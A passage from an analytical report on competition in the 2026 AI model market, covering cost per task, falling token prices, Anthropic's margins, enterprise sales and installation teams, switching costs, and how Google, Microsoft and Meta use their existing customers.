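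| Model and effort setting | Index score | Cost per task | List price, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest | 58 | $10.04 | $4 and $20 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 57 | $6.24 | not given |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, highest | 55 | $1.27 | $2 and $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, lowest | 35 | $0.98 | $4 and $20 |

Opus costs twice as much as Sol per token but eight times as much per task, so it must have used roughly four times as many tokens. Turning down its effort lowers the cost, but at about a dollar a task, Opus scores 20 points less than Sol.

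We can roughly estimate what the last three points could be worth by treating the scores as success rates, so that Opus completes 58 tasks in 100 and Sol completes 55. This is a simplification, since the Index averages several kinds of score. If a program can check the result at almost no cost, the buyer should choose Sol and retry the failures. If failures were independent, two attempts with Sol would succeed 80% of the time and cost at most $2.54, while one attempt with Opus would succeed 58% of the time and cost $10.04.

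Opus can become the cheaper choice when a person has to check each attempt, because it needs slightly fewer attempts and so fewer reviews. With these numbers, that happens once a review costs more than about $160, perhaps two hours of a specialist's time.

Over 100 tasks that allow only one attempt, Opus would cost $877 more and succeed three more times, so each extra success costs $292. That is little to pay when a failed change would take a payment system down for an hour, but a lot for a draft that a colleague will rewrite anyway.

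The three-point difference in the average also varies by task. On research-level physics problems, Sol scored 69% and Opus 61%, so a physicist using Opus would pay eight times as much for a worse result. On scientific research tasks the two were almost level, at 58% and 59%. Opus did lead at making software changes that a maintainer would accept, scoring 46% against 42% for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper OpenAI model that costs $0.96 per Index task. If coding tasks cost as much as the average task, Opus would be a better buy than Terra whenever reviewing a change costs more than about $94. A senior engineer can spend an hour reviewing a difficult change, so Anthropic's price can make sense for some software companies, even though Replit, whose users mostly want a working app quickly, does not pay it.

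### Cheaper tokens and flat spending

Kharazian reported in November that the average price of a token had fallen by 21% in a month among businesses that use Ramp, while their spending on AI had risen by only 1.65%. If their spending on tokens grew at about the same rate, they used roughly 29% more tokens. Tunguz had already found this pattern in Ramp's earlier data, with use up 50% since July and prices down 41%. Those figures imply that spending on tokens fell by about 11%.

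An average price can fall without any developer charging less. If a firm buys 10 million tokens at $5 per million and 10 million at $1, it pays $3 per million on average. If it adds another 10 million at $1, the average drops to $2.33, although neither price has changed. Tunguz's figures include some of this effect, because the most expensive models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to the mid-40s as companies made cheaper models their default.

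In the October fall, by contrast, the frontier models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5% (Kharazian counts Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra as frontier models). If prices had not changed, businesses would have bought about 4% more tokens from these models and 4% fewer from the rest. The total would have stayed nearly flat, but it grew by more than a quarter. So either developers charged less, through lower list prices or discounts, or customers moved to a cheaper model within the same group, for example from Opus to Sol.

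That last possibility limits what we can infer about competition from the 69.5%. The figure is good evidence that businesses don't regard a small model as a substitute for a large one. But Sol, at $1.27 per Index task, and Fable 5.1, at $13.04, both count as frontier models, so the share would not change if every Anthropic customer switched to Sol and spent the same amount. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models could be close substitutes even though both sell for far more than Luna.

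Ramp's figures for each developer fit a commodity market less well. Over October, spending on OpenAI's tokens grew by 2.1% and spending on Anthropic's grew by 0.5%. If customers saw the two companies' models as interchangeable, OpenAI's discounts should have reduced Anthropic's sales, unless Anthropic matched them. Some customers may need more than a month to switch, since few companies can do it as fast as Replit.

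New kinds of work may raise spending again, though not necessarily on the expensive models. In October, customer service departments accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian expects much of that work to go to fast, cheap models. He also expects SpaceX to add to the pressure on prices. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid SpaceX for AI rose from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October.

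### What Anthropic's margin leaves out

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a "cost of revenue" of $2.4 billion, according to Kahn. That leaves a gross margin of about 85%. If Claude were a commodity, rivals would soon push that margin down by charging less.

The 85% gross margin leaves out several large costs. Futurum Group explains that Anthropic counts the cloud companies' cut of its sales as a sales and marketing cost, so the cut does not reduce the gross margin. This probably accounts for part of the difference between the 85% and the roughly 75% that, according to Parekh, Anthropic quoted to a business partner. The margin also leaves out the cost of training new models, and Anthropic would lose customers to developers that kept training if it stopped.

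Anthropic's total computing costs include that training. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, up from 67 cents in the last quarter of 2025. The figure for the third quarter was $1.72, according to Sacra. Anthropic therefore had 52% of its revenue left after computing costs in the second quarter and 42% in the third.

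Anthropic attributes this drop in its margins mainly to the expensive short-term computing. Nolan reports that, according to the amended prospectus, price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. It had grown by 144% in the previous quarter, so lower prices directly explain only about five of the nearly 100 percentage points by which growth slowed.

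The $600 million excludes revenue lost when customers left or gave OpenAI work they would otherwise have given Claude. It also excludes any extra use that the lower prices encouraged, which would offset part of the loss. The slowdown may also have causes other than price, including the unpopular Opus models and Fable's data rules. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is approaching saturation.

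Anthropic also told investors that its net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September. This means that for every $1 customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $9, even after subtracting those who had left. The figure rules out a mass departure over the year as a whole. But most of the growth came in the first half, and a customer whose spending grew twentyfold by July and then halved would still show a tenfold increase.

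Anthropic's high margin is therefore mostly evidence about the period before the price war. Until June, customers were willing to pay several times what it cost to serve them. Because the margin was so high, Anthropic could afford to cut prices when OpenAI did, and OpenAI had reason to think customers would find a large discount hard to refuse.

### A faster fall than the earlier trend

Token prices had been falling for years before OpenAI and Anthropic began fighting over Replit. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 list prices from 2020 to early 2026, sorted the models into three price tiers and fitted a curve of steady percentage decline to each:

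price after t years = starting price × exp(−λ × t)

Here λ is the rate of decline, and the price halves every 0.693/λ years. Du found that prices halved every 1.10 years among cheap models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones. Prices among the most expensive models showed no clear trend because developers kept introducing costly new ones, especially models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

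At these rates, a cheap model's price would fall by about 5% in a month and a mid-priced one's by about 4%, whereas Ramp's average fell by 21%. OpenAI's cut to Luna would have taken about two and a half years at the usual pace for cheap models. The comparison is loose because Du uses list prices, while Ramp measures what firms paid for the mix of models they chose. But that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

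The evidence for Du's tiers is weaker than the precise half-lives suggest. The curves explain only 19% of the variation in prices among cheap models and 31% among mid-priced ones. Because the tiers are defined by price, a top model that becomes cheaper can drop out of the top tier, which makes a decline there harder to find. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are among the most capable models on sale, but both count as mid-priced under Du's cut-off of $5 per million input tokens. Du also illustrates the decline of the mid-priced tier with GPT-4 at $30, which belongs in the top tier by the same rule.

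The study does identify an earlier price war. Prices began falling faster around May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5, a sixth of GPT-4's price. OpenAI's revenue still grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025 because customers' use rose much faster than prices fell. In October 2026, use on Ramp was growing only just fast enough to offset the cheaper tokens. If that continues, a developer that wants to grow will have to take revenue from a rival or find work that companies have not yet given to AI.

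## OpenAI and Anthropic build sales forces and installation teams

To take revenue from a rival, or to find new work for AI inside a large company, a developer needs people who can win the contract and then get the model running. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that Denise Dresser, chief executive of the workplace messaging company Slack, would become its chief revenue officer (OpenAI, 2025). She would be responsible for sales to organisations and for "customer success", which means helping customers get results after they have signed. Forlini (2026), in *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer?*, puts the commercial organisation she ran at about 1,200 people.

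Eight months later, on 13 August, OpenAI (2026) announced that Dali Rajic, president of the Google-owned cybersecurity company Wiz, would replace Dresser, and that an outside partner would help it build the sales team. According to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026), Dresser had also been filling in for two other senior executives, both of whom left that summer. The head of sales for the Americas was also leaving, after five months. Current and former employees told Forlini that the constant change was exhausting.

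Despite the turnover, OpenAI's annualised revenue from business customers rose 32% in July, mostly because of big companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came close to Anthropic's best model on the Intelligence Index, was on sale by mid-July. A sales force can't improve that much in a month, so the new model probably explains part of the increase. But large contracts take months to negotiate, so Dresser's team may have won some of that business in the spring.

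### Most of Anthropic's selling costs go to other companies

Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). This was about 19% of its operating costs of roughly $17 billion. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.15 billion on staff.

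These figures appear to show a rapid shift towards selling. *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026) gives the same cost a year earlier as $120 million. The cost grew 26-fold while revenue grew 14-fold, so it rose from 10% of revenue to 19%.

However, very little of the increase paid for salespeople. About $2.7 billion of it went on fees to channel partners, the companies through which Anthropic sells Claude. Futurum Group explains that these fees include the cloud companies' cut, so they rise automatically when Amazon or Google sells more Claude. Another $273 million went on marketing and advertising, leaving roughly $80 million for everything else. Salespeople's wages are probably part of the separate $3.15 billion for staff.

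The wages of sales staff and customer engineers can't be large next to Anthropic's computing bill. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees in total, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). If a quarter of them worked in these roles, at the average cost per employee, they would have cost about $0.8 billion in the half-year. That is under 5% of operating costs and less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing.

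OpenAI's sales force also looks small for its revenue. The September estimates imply that businesses pay OpenAI about $24 billion a year, or $20 million for each of the 1,200 people in its commercial organisation. Even at $500,000 a year each, these employees would cost only 2.5% of that revenue.

Anthropic's partner fees are some evidence that access to customers is becoming more valuable. In the first half of 2025 they were at most 10 cents per dollar of revenue, because the whole selling budget was no larger than that. A year later they were about 17 cents. Either a larger share of Anthropic's sales went through partners or the partners took a larger cut. The first explanation is more likely because Anthropic had added Microsoft's cloud. But the fees would also have risen if Claude had become more useful to large companies, which often prefer to buy through a cloud account, and they had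 bought much more of it.

### Why a few accounts can pay for expensive selling

Kharazian found that, on Ramp, 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Suppose an account manager and an engineer together cost $1 million a year, and the developer keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue after serving costs. The two employees would have to bring in $2 million a year in extra sales to cover their cost. The table applies Kharazian's October figures for AI spending to firms with 200 employees.

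| Firm | AI spending per employee per month | Spending per year | Increase that would pay for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $16 | $39,000 | 5,100% |
| Top 10% | $801 | $1.9 million | 104% |
| Top 1% | $10,200 | $24.5 million | 8% |

An installation team could pay for itself at a firm in the top 1% just by helping one more department use the model. It could never recover its cost at the median firm, so firms like that have to sign up on a website and solve their own problems.

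Anthropic's revenue is similarly concentrated. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, which works out to an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. About 250 customers had each paid at least $10 million over the preceding year, while some 40 million small customers paid an average of about $230 a year.

But the technology and finance startups that spend the most through Ramp often have engineers who can install a model without help, and some can replace it in days, as Replit did. For these customers, an account manager mainly negotiates price and computing capacity. Installation teams have more to offer banks, retailers and manufacturers. Kharazian found that heavy AI spending per employee had hardly spread to these sectors. OpenAI appears to be pursuing them, since its head of sales for the Americas told Forlini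 that her team grouped customers by industry, including telecommunications, retail, consumer goods and manufacturing.

### How a large company buys a model

Suppose an insurer wants an agent that reads claims, checks them against the policies and drafts decisions. It would probably begin with a trial on a few hundred old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Before the trial, a good salesperson tries to agree with the insurer on what counts as success, and to find a manager there who will argue for the project.

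A developer that sends engineers to help with the trial can beat a slightly better model, unless its rival sends engineers too. Suppose two models get 72% and 75% of the claims right with simple instructions, and a month of work on instructions and examples would add ten points to either. If only the weaker model's developer sends engineers, its model wins by 82% to 75%. If both developers do, the better model wins by 85% to 82%.

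The insurer's staff then conduct a security review, asking where customers' data will go, how long the developer keeps it and what the agent can do without approval. The model's intelligence hardly matters in this review, and one unacceptable answer can end the sale. A salesperson can get documents and exceptions approved quickly, and an engineer may be able to redesign the system so that less data leaves the insurer.

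Lawyers and purchasing staff then negotiate the contract, including the price, the minimum spend and who pays when something goes wrong. Agents make liability difficult to settle. Franzen reports that Anthropic considers it unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the company using it and whether contractual limits on liability will hold. An insurer whose agent could wrongly approve thousands of claims will want these questions settled before it signs. If the insurer already has a contract with a cloud company that sells the model, it may be able to skip much of this negotiation.

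After the contract is signed, somebody has to connect the agent to the insurer's data. The policies may be in several databases, one of them decades old, and the agent needs permission to read them without being able to change the wrong record. Engineers posted with the customer probably make the most difference here, because even the best model can't check a claim against a policy it can't read. The claims staff also need training in which cases to give the agent and how to check its work. If they don't use the agent, the insurer has little reason to renew.

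When the contract comes up for renewal, the insurer compares what it paid with what it gained. By then the account manager will have tried to find further uses, such as fraud checks, and to collect evidence of hours saved. A rival can offer a better model or a discount, but if the insurer switched, it would have to repeat the security review, some of the connection work and perhaps some of the training.

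Rajic uses MEDDPICC, a software industry sales method that covers most of these stages. It is named after eight things to establish about a possible sale, including who controls the budget, how the customer will decide, what paperwork the customer requires and which competitors are involved. The answers help a company predict which deals will close. Managers who follow this approach also count each new salesperson's first meetings and product demonstrations, and within months dismiss those who fall behind. The method could make OpenAI's sales more predictable, which investors will want before the company sells shares to the public.

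### Consultancies and software firms

Neither developer can send its own engineers to every customer. OpenAI has more than two million business customers, or over 1,600 for each person in the commercial organisation that Dresser ran. Developers therefore rely on other firms to do much of the selling and installation.

Anthropic has committed an initial $100 million to a partner network that pays for training, technical support and joint marketing, according to Sacra. The consultancy Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 of its employees. PwC, another consultancy, uses Claude internally and in client projects, and reports cutting one insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Anthropic's salespeople can cite that result to other insurers, but PwC has an interest in reporting its successes, and redesigning the process may have saved as much time as the model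 did.

Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, has a multi-year, $200 million agreement with Anthropic that includes joint selling. Such a partner can shorten the connection stage because it already holds the customer's data. Anthropic has also put $100 million into a "Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency", according to a headline accompanying Haranas's article. The name plays on "forward-deployed engineer", the software industry's term for a supplier's engineer who works inside a customer's company.

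Rajic may lead OpenAI to sell more through partners. In CRN's *OpenAI Hires Google’s Wiz President As New CRO To ‘Scale’ AI Models*, the head of a Google Cloud reseller says Rajic advocated selling through partners while at Wiz.

Partners help a developer reach more customers, but they are not very loyal to it. Cloud companies and software firms can also sell rival models. Consultancies are paid for installation, so a client that changes models may give them another project. Consultants who have installed Claude at one bank have also learned a lot that would help them install GPT at another.

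A developer can also lose customers by selling finished products. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Such a firm has a reason to leave even if Claude is the better model, because its payments to Anthropic help fund a competitor.

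### When installation keeps out an equal or better rival

Xu and colleagues also give an exact condition for when know-how built around one model keeps a company from moving to an equally good rival at the same price. The company compares what the next round of adaptation would cost with each model:

cost of staying = basic cost / (1 + k × Q)

cost of moving = basic cost / (1 + η)

Here Q is how much the company has used the first model, and k is how much the company has learned about that particular model from each unit of use. η (eta) is the first developer's openness, meaning the documentation, tools and other material it has published. Some of this material also makes a rival's model easier to adapt. The company stays with the first model if k × Q is at least η.

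In one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, k is 0.03. If η is 0.30 and the developer charges its higher price, Q is 10.4 and k × Q is 0.312. A project with a basic cost of $1 million would then cost $762,000 with the old model and $769,000 with the new one, so the company stays with the old model. If the developer publishes more and η rises to 0.55, adaptation becomes easier before the rival arrives and Q rises to 12.4, but k × Q is only 0.372. The project would then cost $729,000 with the old model and $645,000 with the new one, so the company moves to the new model.

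Openness therefore brings in more business at first but makes customers easier to lose. With these numbers, the developer's total profit is about 36 units if it limits η to 0.32, the highest value at which the customer stays. If it publishes everything and the customer leaves, it earns about 25. A developer in this position would do well to make its tools useful with its own models and hard to use with other developers' models.

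Xu and colleagues assume that the two models are equally good, but their formulas can be extended to a rival with a better model. If nothing the first developer publishes helps with the rival's model, η is zero, Q is 8 and k × Q is 0.24. The company's profit from staying is then proportional to 1.24 times the square of what it earns per unit of use after paying the developer. The earnings are squared because a more valuable application also justifies more investment in it. To win the customer, the rival's model would have to raise those earnings by more than about 11%, since the square root of 1.24 is about 1.11.

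If half of the company's experience carried over to the rival's model, an improvement of just over 5% would be enough. The effect of posting engineers with a customer is therefore uncertain. The engineers can encourage heavy use early on and build systems around features that only their employer offers, and both make it harder for the customer to leave. But they also clean up data, write tests with known answers and teach staff to check an agent's work. All of this would be useful with a rival's model, and the customer needs good tests to find out whether that model is better.

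Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the effect's strength in practice by giving teams different amounts of experience with one model and comparing how much it costs them to adapt it to new tasks. They assume a buyer considers only its current profit when deciding how much to adapt, but real companies can anticipate lock-in, and many protect themselves by keeping a second supplier.

Contracts add only limited protection against losing customers. Anthropic's contracted future revenue grew by 28% between the end of June and the end of September, to $13.8 billion, according to Sacra. That was still less than one quarter's revenue, which had grown by 47%, so customers' commitments to future spending were not yet growing as fast as Anthropic's sales.

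### How many customers build on one developer's platform

A VentureBeat survey of agent platforms from August 2026 gives some idea of how deeply customers have integrated each developer's products. These platforms control which agents run, what each may access and what happens when a step fails. A company that builds many agents on one platform will usually find that platform harder to replace than a model it calls through an API.

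Marshall reports that 52 of the 75 organisations using OpenAI's agent platform (69%) said it was their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's (38%). If these figures are representative, OpenAI's corporate users depend on it more than its smaller share of corporate spending suggests.

The respondents may well be unrepresentative. They chose to take part, and the 169 qualifying organisations were mostly mid-sized companies outside the technology industry, so the survey largely misses the firms that spend the most. Organisations that used both platforms count in both groups, although each could name only one as its main platform. In a random sample of this size, the 31-point gap would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, that calculation doesn't correct for who chose to respond.

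The survey's earlier rounds are another reason for caution. Microsoft had the most popular main platform in April and May, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Companies don't rebuild their agent systems every month, so most of these changes probably came from differences in who responded. Marshall treats the August results as a snapshot rather than a trend.

Anthropic's low figure could also mean that its customers are newer and still experimenting. Among organisations planning to adopt, add or replace a platform within a year, 36 were considering Anthropic's, compared with the 45 already using it. For OpenAI the numbers were 41 and 75. Some customers may make a platform they are trying their main one, and a good installation team could affect how many do.

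Many of the companies surveyed want to avoid depending on one developer. Their main concern about letting a model developer control their agents was inflexibility across models and tools for 28%, and lock-in for another 16%. A third expected to combine a developer's tools with outside software by the end of 2026, while 26% expected to rely on a service managed by the developer. In Xu and colleagues' terms, a company that coordinates its agents with outside software can carry more of its know-how to another model.

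### More selling does not mean that quality matters less

OpenAI and Anthropic would be hiring salespeople even if one of them had a much better model, because both are growing fast. OpenAI, for example, doubled its number of business customers in a year.

Better models can also make installation more valuable. A company needs little help to give its staff a chatbot that answers questions, but an agent that settles insurance claims needs access to databases, limits on what it can do, agreed rules on liability and trained people to check it. Spending on engineers at customers' offices could therefore rise as models become able to do more of a company's work.

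OpenAI's choices suggest that it considers sales important to competing with Anthropic. It recruited two prominent sales executives within nine months, and Axios reports that Brockman, the co-founder who now oversees much of the company's operations, wants OpenAI to overtake Anthropic in corporate adoption. But OpenAI also released new models and cut prices during the same period, so the hiring doesn't show that it thought the models had become interchangeable.

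The cost of winning each new dollar of revenue would be better evidence than the number of salespeople of whether selling decides who wins customers. If buyers saw no difference between the models, two sales teams pursuing the same insurer would largely cancel each other out, and both companies would have to spend more to win the same business. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 3 cents per dollar of revenue on marketing and other selling costs, not counting partner fees and wages, so customers were evidently not hard to persuade. Its growth has slowed since then and OpenAI has become a stronger competitor, so a sharp rise in that figure in the second half of the year would be a clearer sign that selling decides the outcome.

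## Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX: what existing customers and devices are worth

OpenAI and Anthropic pay salespeople, consultancies and cloud companies to reach customers that some of their rivals already had. Google had Search, Android phones and the Chrome browser before it had a competitive model. Microsoft had Office, Meta had WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and SpaceX had the social network X and later added the coding tool Cursor. If access to customers decides who wins when models are similar in quality, these four companies should be gaining on OpenAI and Anthropic in revenue as well as users.

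### How defaults and bundles work

A default, the product people get when they make no choice, becomes more valuable as models become similar in quality. Changing it may take only a minute, but people won't bother unless the alternative is enough of an improvement. Suppose phone owners will switch assistants only for one they value at $5 a year more. If a rival's model is so good that most owners value it at $20 more, most of them switch. If the two models are about equally good and tastes shift the difference by a few dollars either way, nearly everybody keeps the assistant that came with the phone.

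A bundle is several products sold for one price. Suppose an office suite that includes an assistant costs a firm $30 per employee, and a separate assistant costs $20. A firm that has the suite already has an assistant, so it will buy the second only if the improvement is worth another $20 per employee. This advantage costs the suite's seller money, because it has to run the bundled assistant for everyone who uses it without charging them extra.

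Defaults and bundles give people access to a product, but people can still ignore it. Even monthly user counts can overstate demand, since someone who opens an app once in 30 days counts as much as someone who works in it all day. Daily use, request volume and payments are better evidence that people want the product.

### Google's billion monthly users

Google has more ways than any other developer to put an assistant in front of people. It has about 90% of the world's search market, 72.5% of phone operating systems and 68% of browser use, according to *The Inference Bottleneck*, an April working paper (Besanson, 2026). Its office software, Workspace, has more than three billion monthly users. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) compiles the figures that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has published for Gemini.

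| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of the Gemini app | 650 million | over 750 million | not given | 950 million | over 1 billion |
| Tokens per minute through Google's API | 7 billion | over 10 billion | 16 billion | 22 billion | nearly 32 billion |

Google's reach alone can't explain Gemini's growth, because Google already had Search, Android and Chrome in 2023, when its chatbot was far less popular. Its models have changed much more since then, going from far behind OpenAI's on Arena in early 2023 to slightly ahead in March 2026. This fits the earlier example of companies A and B, in which easier access wins many more customers once the quality gap has closed. But Gemini would also have grown if people had simply noticed it was better and downloaded it.

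People are also using the Gemini app more often. Its daily users tripled in the year to July 2026, according to IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026). Over roughly the same period, its monthly users about doubled, from 450 million in 2025, according to Besanson, to 950 million. The average monthly user therefore opened the app on about 40% more days.

Comscore, which measures online audiences, found a similar trend in the United States. According to Rijo, Comscore estimated that Gemini's share of requests to seven assistants rose from 17% in January to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore didn't disclose the size of its sample. Gemini's gain accounts for 13 of the 20 points ChatGPT lost. Claude, which isn't preinstalled on any phone or browser, also gained, so some people were leaving ChatGPT, the most famous assistant, for one they had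 to seek out.

People see Google's most widely used AI product without choosing to. AI Overviews, the answers that appear above ordinary search results, had more than two billion monthly users when the Gemini app had 750 million. *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes AI Overviews, AI Mode (a conversational version of Search) and ordinary Search as merging into one product. Google's chief executive had already called the combination of AI Overviews and AI Mode "one seamless search experience" in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026).

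The two billion figure mostly measures how many people use Google Search. The increase in their searches is better evidence that they value the answers. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that Pichai credited AI features with the fastest growth in searches in five years. Questions in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches, which suggests that people ask it things they would not have typed into the old search box.

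It is harder to tell what the Gemini app earns because, as Rijo notes, Alphabet's third-quarter documents contain no figures for the app's revenue, paying subscribers or daily users. Pichai described the company's approach to AI in Search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization". On 9 October Google removed two of the three Gemini models from free accounts, leaving only Flash-Lite, and consumers have to pay for Gemini 4 Argon. Most people who use the app for free can't choose Google's best models, so the app's reach doesn't measure demand for them.

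### What Apple bought, and what Google didn't get

Apple and Google buy from each other, and their agreements give rough prices for both a model and a default placement. On 12 January 2026, a joint statement published by Google (2026) announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would base its next models on Gemini and use them to help power Siri. The companies did not disclose the terms, but Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year (*Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri*, 2026).

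Google pays Apple far more to be the default search engine on the iPhone than Apple pays Google to use Gemini in Siri. Novyny.LIVE's *Apple to integrate Google’s Gemini AI into Siri* gives an estimate of $20 billion a year for the search deal. Fortune (2026) counts about 1.5 billion iPhone users, so each year Apple pays roughly 67 cents per user for Gemini and receives about $13 per user for the search default.

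The comparison exaggerates how much more reach is worth than a model. Google earns money from searches by selling advertisements, and nobody has yet shown that an assistant's answers are worth as much. Google's cost of supplying the model also affects the price, since a seller with spare capacity can accept any price above cost. Still, Apple had a choice of suppliers. Anthropic would have cost $1.5 billion a year, according to reporting collected in APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*. A buyer with two good models to choose from can hold down the price of either, but only Apple can sell Google the default place on iPhones.

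The joint statement attributes Apple's decision to quality and calls Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for Apple's models. Price may also have mattered. If Apple thought Claude was about as good as Gemini, saving half a billion dollars a year could have decided the choice.

Fortune suggested in January that Google's agreement with Apple could give it a foothold among iPhone users and perhaps a share of what they spend through Siri. The version of Siri that Apple presented in June gives Google less. Miller (2026), in *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, quotes Apple's head of software as saying "we use none of the models that Google deploys to their customers". Siri also doesn't use the Gemini app, the servers Google runs for its customers, or Google Search. Pritchard (2026), in *Gemini-Powered Siri*, counts five models that Apple built from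 Gemini and notes that the new Siri is not available in the EU.

Apple also controls what people see. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* describes reports that the agreement is a cloud-computing contract and that Apple adapts the models and designs the interface itself. The new Siri app opens to Siri and lets people switch quickly to ChatGPT, according to Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*. People therefore see OpenAI's brand in the app, although Siri's own models are based on Google's technology. Google receives a fee, but iPhone owners who get used to Siri have no particular reason to open Gemini. If Apple later replaces Google's models with Anthropic's, many iPhone owners may not notice.

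### Why Google lost corporate customers' spending

Google's position weakened among companies that buy models through an API, despite its reach. Menlo Ventures estimates that Google's share of their spending fell from 21% in November 2025 to 9% in September 2026.

Google's API sales probably still grew. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies' total spending on AI deployment rose 5.4-fold in a year. If API spending grew at that rate, a supplier whose share fell from 21% to 9% would have increased its sales about 2.3-fold. Google's API also processed about 4.6 times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Together, these figures would mean that customers used much more of Gemini but paid about half as much per token. The calculation is rough because the periods differ slightly and Menlo's estimates come partly from a survey.

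Cheap models explain part of this. The Decoder reported in the summer that Pichai saw "tons of demand" for the inexpensive Flash models. He also conceded that Google needed a more capable base model to catch up with the leading developers. Google had no model stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro ready when companies began spending heavily on coding agents. It released the first Gemini 4 models only in October, after Menlo's estimate.

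A phone or browser does little to help Google sell to these customers. A programmer who wants an agent to repair a large body of code has no reason to choose the one already on their phone. Workspace reaches companies more directly, but Menlo counts employees' use of Gemini inside it as application spending, separate from API spending. By April, Google had more than eight million paid seats for Gemini Enterprise at over 2,800 companies, by Besanson's count. Google's total business with companies has therefore held up better than its API share.

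Google had access to large companies through its cloud business, whose revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Kanchwala. The cloud business has salespeople and existing contracts, the advantages that should matter most if models were interchangeable. But it also sells Claude, so Google earns part of the revenue when a cloud customer chooses Anthropic's model over Google's.

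Gemini 4 is a good test of why Google's share of API spending fell, because Google's models have improved a lot since Menlo's September estimate while its reach has hardly changed. If Google wins back API spending over the next year, quality was probably the main problem. If it doesn't, switching costs or programmers' preferences may matter more than the test scores suggest.

### Microsoft: a paid assistant for one seat in thirty

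According to Besanson's figures for the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft had 450 million paid commercial seats for Microsoft 365 (formerly Office), and 15 million of them (3.3%) also had a paid Copilot seat. Even including people who used Copilot without a paid seat, the product had only 33 million active users, equal to about 7% of Microsoft 365 seats.

Microsoft had a strong advantage in selling Copilot because its customers had already approved it as a supplier, stored their documents with it and used its programs all day. But companies had to pay extra for the full version of Copilot, so it was not bundled as in the earlier example. A manager could compare its price with that of ChatGPT or Claude and decide that another product was worth more. Copilot's share of people who paid for AI fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026.

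Even a small share of so many seats can be a large business. At Copilot's launch price of $30 a month, 15 million seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year before discounts. To match that, a startup would need to win 15 million employees one company at a time. Microsoft's existing customer base evidently helps it sell Copilot, but 29 out of 30 seats still lacked it more than two years after launch.

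Microsoft had relied mainly on OpenAI's models, but from September 2025 it let customers use Claude in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. In March 2026 it added Claude to Copilot's research feature and to the agents that work in Excel, Word and PowerPoint. It also built a new product, Copilot Cowork, on Anthropic's agent technology. This suggests that Office customers would not accept just any adequate model, since Microsoft would otherwise have had little reason to pay a second supplier and take on the work of supporting both.

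Besanson attributes the change to competition from Gemini and Claude and to scrutiny by European regulators. Anthropic gained access to Office users without building an office suite, and it gets paid when they use Claude. A developer with a good enough model can therefore reach customers through a company whose own product needs improving.

### Meta: billions of users, few corporate buyers

Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, where several billion people could open it without installing anything. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that it had reached a billion monthly users, even though the company's Llama 4 model had just ranked poorly on Arena. Google had much better models but didn't announce a billion monthly users for Gemini until autumn 2026. Evidently, a billion people a month will try a mediocre assistant if it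 is in the search bar of an app they open every day.

Companies that had to choose a model mostly chose one from a developer other than Meta. Menlo estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 95% of API spending in September 2026, leaving 5% for Meta and everyone else. An obvious reason is the weakness of Meta's models.

Meta also had the wrong customers for selling tokens. Most people use WhatsApp to talk to friends, and few of them decide which model their employer uses. Meta's advertisers are businesses, but it deals with their marketing departments rather than the engineers who build software. Meta also let anyone download the Llama models, so a company that ran them on its own machines or paid a cloud company to do so might rely heavily on Llama without paying Meta anything.

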